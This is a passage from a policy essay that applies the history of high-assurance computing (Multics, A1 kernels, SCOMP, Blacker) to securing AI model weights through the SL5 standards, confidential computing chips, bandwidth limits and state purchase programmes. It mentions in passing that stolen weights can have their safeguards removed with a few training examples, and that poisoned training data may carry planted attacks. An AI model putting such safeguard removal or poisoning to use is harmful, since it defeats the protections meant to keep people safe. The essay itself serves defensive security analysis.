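Lipner is right about how the market operated, but his claim that customers did not value the features is too broad. He mentions informal reports that mandatory controls were useful at the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies kept looking for multilevel products, and several thousand copies of NetTop went to government users who wanted to keep networks apart. Type enforcement, another mandatory control, now runs on ordinary Linux servers and Android phones through SELinux. Customers mostly rejected secrecy labels and the expensive assurance evidence.

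Schell is right that the method worked, within limits. The A1 kernels still had covert channels, and trusted programs still had to decide what to release. The claim that nothing has matched those kernels is out of date, because seL4 has a proof of its code, which A1 never required. But seL4 is also a small kernel that checks access, so it supports Schell's view of the method. Its limited sales support Lipner's view of the market.

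Karger and Schell thought there were only four ways to explain why people in 2002 trusted systems weaker than Multics. The systems might be more secure than they seemed, the attackers less capable, the information less valuable, or people might be unwilling or unable to recognise the need for something better. They left out a fifth explanation, that many classified offices had put their weak systems on separate networks. Separate networks do not help a bank or a hospital on the Internet, so Karger and Schell's concern still applies outside those offices.

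"Thirty Years Later: Lessons from the Multics Security Evaluation" (2002) predicted that within another thirty years there would be either "horrific cyber disasters" that deprived society of much of the value of computers or products that delivered effective security. Twenty-four years later, computers have kept most of that value, and most of them still run on kernels that nobody has proved secure.

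A mainstream computer with an A1 rating, current hardware and the software its customers already used could have settled the argument. Digital came closest to building one, but it cancelled its kernel before sales could show how many people would pay for it.

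## What this history implies for state-built AI infrastructure security

An AI company's most valuable secret is often a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies these files has the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that a thief could easily use them. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fairly few extra training examples did this and left the model's abilities intact.

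Gekker and colleagues give two reasons for a state to help protect the weights. Companies lack some of the necessary powers, such as the power to run counterintelligence against foreign spies. And a company pays for each extra layer of security while much of the benefit goes to the country, so it will stop adding layers too early. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from the recommendations. But the second reason has independent support, because Ross Anderson described the same problem and government offices showed it in the 1980s.

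*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of protection. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. In 1972 the Anderson panel thought that breaking into almost any computer would cost under $3,000.

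### Where weight security stands

A leader of the SL5 Task Force said in *Security*, a 2025 talk, that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. The task force is a non-profit group of engineers from AI companies, government and data centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

Its March 2026 draft standard describes a network with no outside connections. The network's "weight enclaves" hold the machines that work directly with the weights, and only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to stop a thief from sending out the weights even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks, which would bring back the "sneakernet" of the 1990s.

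Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3, which covers moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and SL4 in two to three years. They estimate that SL5 would take five years or more and require active help from national security agencies. The task force's date is earlier, but it is for having the option of SL5, not for having facilities already running at that level.

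Thiergart and colleagues are frank about what is missing:

- **Chips.** The accelerators that run AI models do not yet meet the standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory, but they depend on a protected area of the main processor to do it, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack.
- **Staff vetting.** A company can ask employees to fill in its own version of the government's clearance form, but it cannot investigate them as a government can.
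- **Poisoned data.** Training data from outside may contain planted attacks, and nobody can reliably detect them.
- **Links between sites.** It is unclear whether even several encryptors in a row can protect a long-distance line against a state.

Government work is at an earlier stage. NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards and Stephen Walker's first choice to house the evaluation centre, has published a draft analysis of AI data centre security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, links the draft to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres and describes the draft's recommendations as basic. The task force presented its SL5 standard at a NIST (2026) workshop in July. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a national "sprint" to SL5.

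### Few buyers, many chips

SCOMP failed with under 30 sales, and the market for SL5 has even fewer customers, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. But each of them buys accelerators in huge numbers, and the design cost per machine depends on the number sold rather than the number of customers. If the extra security features cost a chip maker a hypothetical $600 million to design and test, a special secure version that sold 20,000 chips would have to recover $30,000 on each. If the maker put the features in every chip and sold two million, it would have to recover only $300 on each.

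Honeywell did something similar when it shipped mandatory controls in every copy of Multics. Chip makers are already doing it with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Gekker and colleagues report that businesses and governments increasingly ask for it so they can use an AI service without exposing their data to the provider's staff. In the 1980s, by contrast, banks had no use for secrecy labels.

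A bank wants protection from a curious administrator at a cloud company, but it has little reason to pay for a chip that resists a foreign agent with a laboratory and physical access. The features today's chips would need to reach SL5 therefore have the fewest buyers, much as Honeywell found with the step from B3 to A1.

AI companies also bear more of the loss from a breach than a government office did. An office whose secrets leaked could carry on, whereas a company could lose its lead over competitors. But the company would still have its customers and its own copy of the weights, and if a foreign state used the stolen copy for military work, most of the harm would fall on other people. Companies' incentive to buy security is therefore somewhere between that of the offices that declined to buy SCOMP and that of the Defense Department, which owned the network that Blacker protected.

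This may change as AI takes over more of the research. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be more valuable for speeding up the company's own work than for answering customers' questions. Stealing the model would then give a rival the company's main advantage. Such a company could also work with a disconnected network more easily, since it would not need to serve the public from it.

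### The six-week delay

The best recent evidence of what a company will give up for weight security comes from Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), explains that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

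This is stronger evidence than customers' interest in the VAX kernel, because those customers had not yet paid anything. Anthropic gave up time that it considered valuable, and Amodei said that no security incident had forced it to. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had taken a similar step. Anthropic could also afford the delay, having raised $81 billion in a share offering that month, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), although one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors would think of a long delay.

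This is not enough evidence of a market for SL5. Amodei did not say how much of the delay was for security and how much was for alignment. Six weeks is about 2 percent of the five years that SL5 might take, and a company that accepts a short delay might still refuse rules that slow its researchers every day. Deutscher also reports that Anthropic is replacing third-party software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, so its own engineers will do at least some of the security work it might otherwise buy from vendors.

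### Eight years of accelerators

The VAX kernel took about eight years to get from conception to its field test. Nvidia introduced its Volta data centre chips in 2017, Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. At that pace, a project that began in 2018 with Volta as its target would have reached its field test in 2026, four generations too late. Nvidia has moved to yearly releases by bringing out improved versions between new designs, so it would make about eight releases in the next eight years, and five in the five years that Gekker and colleagues allow for SL5.

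Digital designed its own processor and could change the microcode, but most AI companies depend on a chip maker. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features must be included before "tapeout", when the chip maker sends the design to the factory. A buyer who asks afterwards has to wait for a later chip. If customers take several chip generations to agree on what to ask for, the result will be another system that runs on outdated hardware.

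Proofs written by AI agents would help with only part of this, because they wouldn't shorten the time it takes to make a chip. Gekker and colleagues also think that fully formally verifying an ordinary accelerator, with its billions of transistors, is likely impractical.

Much of SL5 does not depend on the chip. Shielded buildings, vetted staff, guarded entrances and encryptors between sites could outlast several generations of accelerators. The draft standard concentrates on these measures because they take years to prepare. A state could start paying for them now without guessing what chips will look like in 2030, as long as the building can supply the power and cooling that later chips need.

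### Code that changes every day

Buyers of SCOMP had to give up their software, whereas an AI company moving to SL5 could keep most of its software but could no longer change it quickly. Researchers who train, adjust or study a model need direct access to its weights, and every program in the enclaves that hold the weights would have to be tested and signed before it runs. The draft standard eases this by letting AI models run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves, but programs that work on the weights would still have to be tested and signed first.

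Signing each program is not enough, because a compromised main computer could combine operations that are harmless on their own into a way of leaking data. One proposed remedy, used in a research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, is to have the accelerator accept only approved sequences of operations. Another is to merge many operations into a few large blocks and check that no combination of the blocks leaks data. The second remedy works without the chip maker's help but makes the company's own software harder to write.

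Each enclave must also fit inside a single facility. Training a model across several sites may therefore be impossible under the bandwidth limit, or may require something like a daily delivery of disks. This could deter companies much more than the price, because a company with data centres in several states would have to choose between meeting the security standard and training the largest model it could.

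Operators of earlier systems responded to rules like these by exempting print spoolers and message programs, which brought back some of the danger. Buyers can also accept weaker protection. SecurityWeek, covering an analysis by the firm Lava Labs, reports that a shortage of suitable processors often leads new AI data centres to use ones with weaker isolation.

### Inspectors instead of grades

The National Computer Security Center's evaluators needed years to rate a product, and the meaning of the criteria changed while they worked. The draft SL5 standard avoids this delay by letting a company's own security chief certify its facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any meaningful assurance. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a well-protected company from a careless one, which is the problem the Orange Book's grades were meant to solve.

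Uncertain requirements could also return. The draft does not yet set the bandwidth limit. It requires heavy radio shielding around the racks in weight enclaves, but does not settle whether lighter shielding would be enough, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A company that starts construction now may later find that it chose wrongly. The argument over "named objects" involved the same problem, but mistakes here would be more expensive because buildings are harder to change than software.

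Gekker and colleagues suggest following the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. This suits AI companies better than a grade does. There are only a few of them, each site is different, and the software changes constantly, so an on-site inspector could follow changes that would make a certificate out of date. Military sites similarly approved LOCK one installation at a time.

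Auditors also have to attack the systems. Amodei proposed that they use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their model weights. Gekker and colleagues note that no commercial testing firm can fully imitate an attack by a leading state, so government agencies would have to do part of the work. The agencies would be reluctant to reveal their best methods, and the companies would be reluctant to let them in.

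### Export rules, old and new

The old State Department rules in effect penalised a manufacturer for making its product more secure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). These controls applied to the models themselves rather than to their security, so Anthropic could not have avoided them by protecting its weights less well.

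The new approach has its own drawback. Digital knew the export rules years in advance and allowed for them in its design, but a company that may have to withdraw a model at any time cannot be sure of the income that would pay for protecting it. With competitors only months behind, 19 days is a long time.

Export rules could also increase demand for security. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to meet a given security level before deploying a model or entering a market. An export licence that depended on good model-weight security would reverse the incentive that Digital faced. The old conflict might still return for chips. If Nvidia built strong tamper protection into every accelerator it sold abroad, American intelligence agencies would find those machines harder to spy on, so some officials might prefer that Nvidia leave the protection out.

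### A narrower secret

Multilevel computers had to let people with different clearances share files, printers and mail. An enclave for model weights has the simpler job of letting programs use one very large file without leaking it. The file's size makes slow leaks much less of a threat. The worst known timing channel in Digital's VAX kernel could still carry 10 bits per second, and at that rate one terabyte of weights would take about 25,000 years to leak.

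The keys that protect the weights are still small. If spies had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from one of the disks that travel between sites, they would need only the 256-bit key to read it, and that key would leak through the same channel in 26 seconds. The covert channels that troubled the kernel designers therefore still matter wherever the keys are.

A bandwidth limit works for the same reason that slow channels are harmless, but it has to be low. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about three months to get out, or about three weeks if the thief first compressed them to a quarter of their size. The same link would carry roughly 31,000 four-character pieces of text a second, enough for about 300 people reading at 100 pieces a second each. That would serve a research team but would be far too little for a public chatbot.

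Besides weights, a company has to protect its insights about how to build models. A later RAND report contrasts weights, which a company can keep in one place, with these insights, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Spies could take the insights without breaking into an enclave. Someone with ordinary access to a model could also train another model to imitate its answers, and Gekker and colleagues treat this as an open problem even when the weights are perfectly guarded.

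### What a programme could build or buy

A state has four main options, and it can combine them:

| Option | Example proposed for AI | Past cases for | Past cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete secure platform | RAND's secure inference data centre | Multics at the Pentagon | SCOMP, the VAX kernel, Autodin II |
| Small trusted component | A secure weight module, or a device that limits outgoing traffic | Blacker, GEMSOS, the Standard Mail Guard | seL4's limited commercial use |
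| Hardened commodity products | Confidential computing on ordinary accelerators | SELinux, Sidewinder | Windows NT's C2 rating |
| Purchase guarantee | Contracts tied to a verified security level | Blacker, which had a committed buyer | Autodin II, whose contract ended in court |

A complete platform makes sense if the state is going to use it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run finished models but not train them. The facilities would divide the system into strictly separated parts, use one-way links, and rely on formal methods for the most critical components. RAND thinks the technology already exists, but it recommends the facilities only for national security, emergency response and trials, because they would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted access.

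That is a sensible restriction. Honeywell and Digital had to persuade customers to accept similar inconveniences, whereas a government that owned the building could impose them. The main risk is that the fixed software and its model would become outdated. The government would then have to pay for regular replacements, or its staff would go back to ordinary commercial services, as they did with computers.

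**A small component** has the best record of the four. GEMSOS and the Standard Mail Guard both found users as small components. Gekker and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, a secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would hold the weights, do all the computation on them, and expose only a narrow set of functions. Firms they cite expect tamper resistance against states to take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

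The module would not be small, though, because it would contain what is effectively a full accelerator. Its makers would have to keep up with Nvidia or sell a slower machine, and the VAX kernel is an example of how that can fail. Gekker and colleagues aim to keep the performance loss under 10 percent, but even that would be costly for a company that spends billions on computing.

The device that limits outgoing traffic seems a better candidate. It would sit between the enclave and everything else, as Blacker's encryption units sat between computers and their network, and nobody would have to replace it when new accelerators arrived. It would also be easier to trust than a mail guard, because it would only have to count bits, not judge whether a message was safe. A state could pay once for its design and proof and give it to every company that trains advanced models. The device would not stop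 an employee from walking out with a disk, so the physical rules would still be necessary.

**Hardening commodity products** would reach the most machines, because the companies are buying these chips anyway. The NSA had far more influence by putting type enforcement into Linux than by paying for LOCK. Confidential computing is the obvious feature to improve. Gekker and colleagues note that there is still no common way to check that different makers' protected areas work properly, and a state could cheaply fund a standard for this. But buyers may take the feature as proof of more security than it provides, as the Defense Information Systems Agency did with Windows NT, and today's commercial versions are not designed to stop the physical attacks that a state could carry out.

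**A purchase guarantee** would address the shortage of willing buyers that damaged most of the earlier products. Nobody has tried one for high-assurance systems, and even "C2 by '92" did not promise any vendor a sale. A guarantee would need money that a later official could not withdraw. It would also need a precise test of success, which Autodin II's contract lacked.

A government purchase promise should also apply to a function rather than a particular product. If the government had promised in 1982 to buy 2,000 copies of Digital's kernel, Digital would probably have finished it, and by 1990 the government would have owned 2,000 slow computers without Ethernet. A promise to pay extra for any accelerator that controls its own memory isolation and passes a physical attack test would still be useful if the winning chip came from a different maker or a later generation. Chip makers would need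 to know about the promise before they finished their designs, so the state would have to write the test before it knew which chips AI companies would use.
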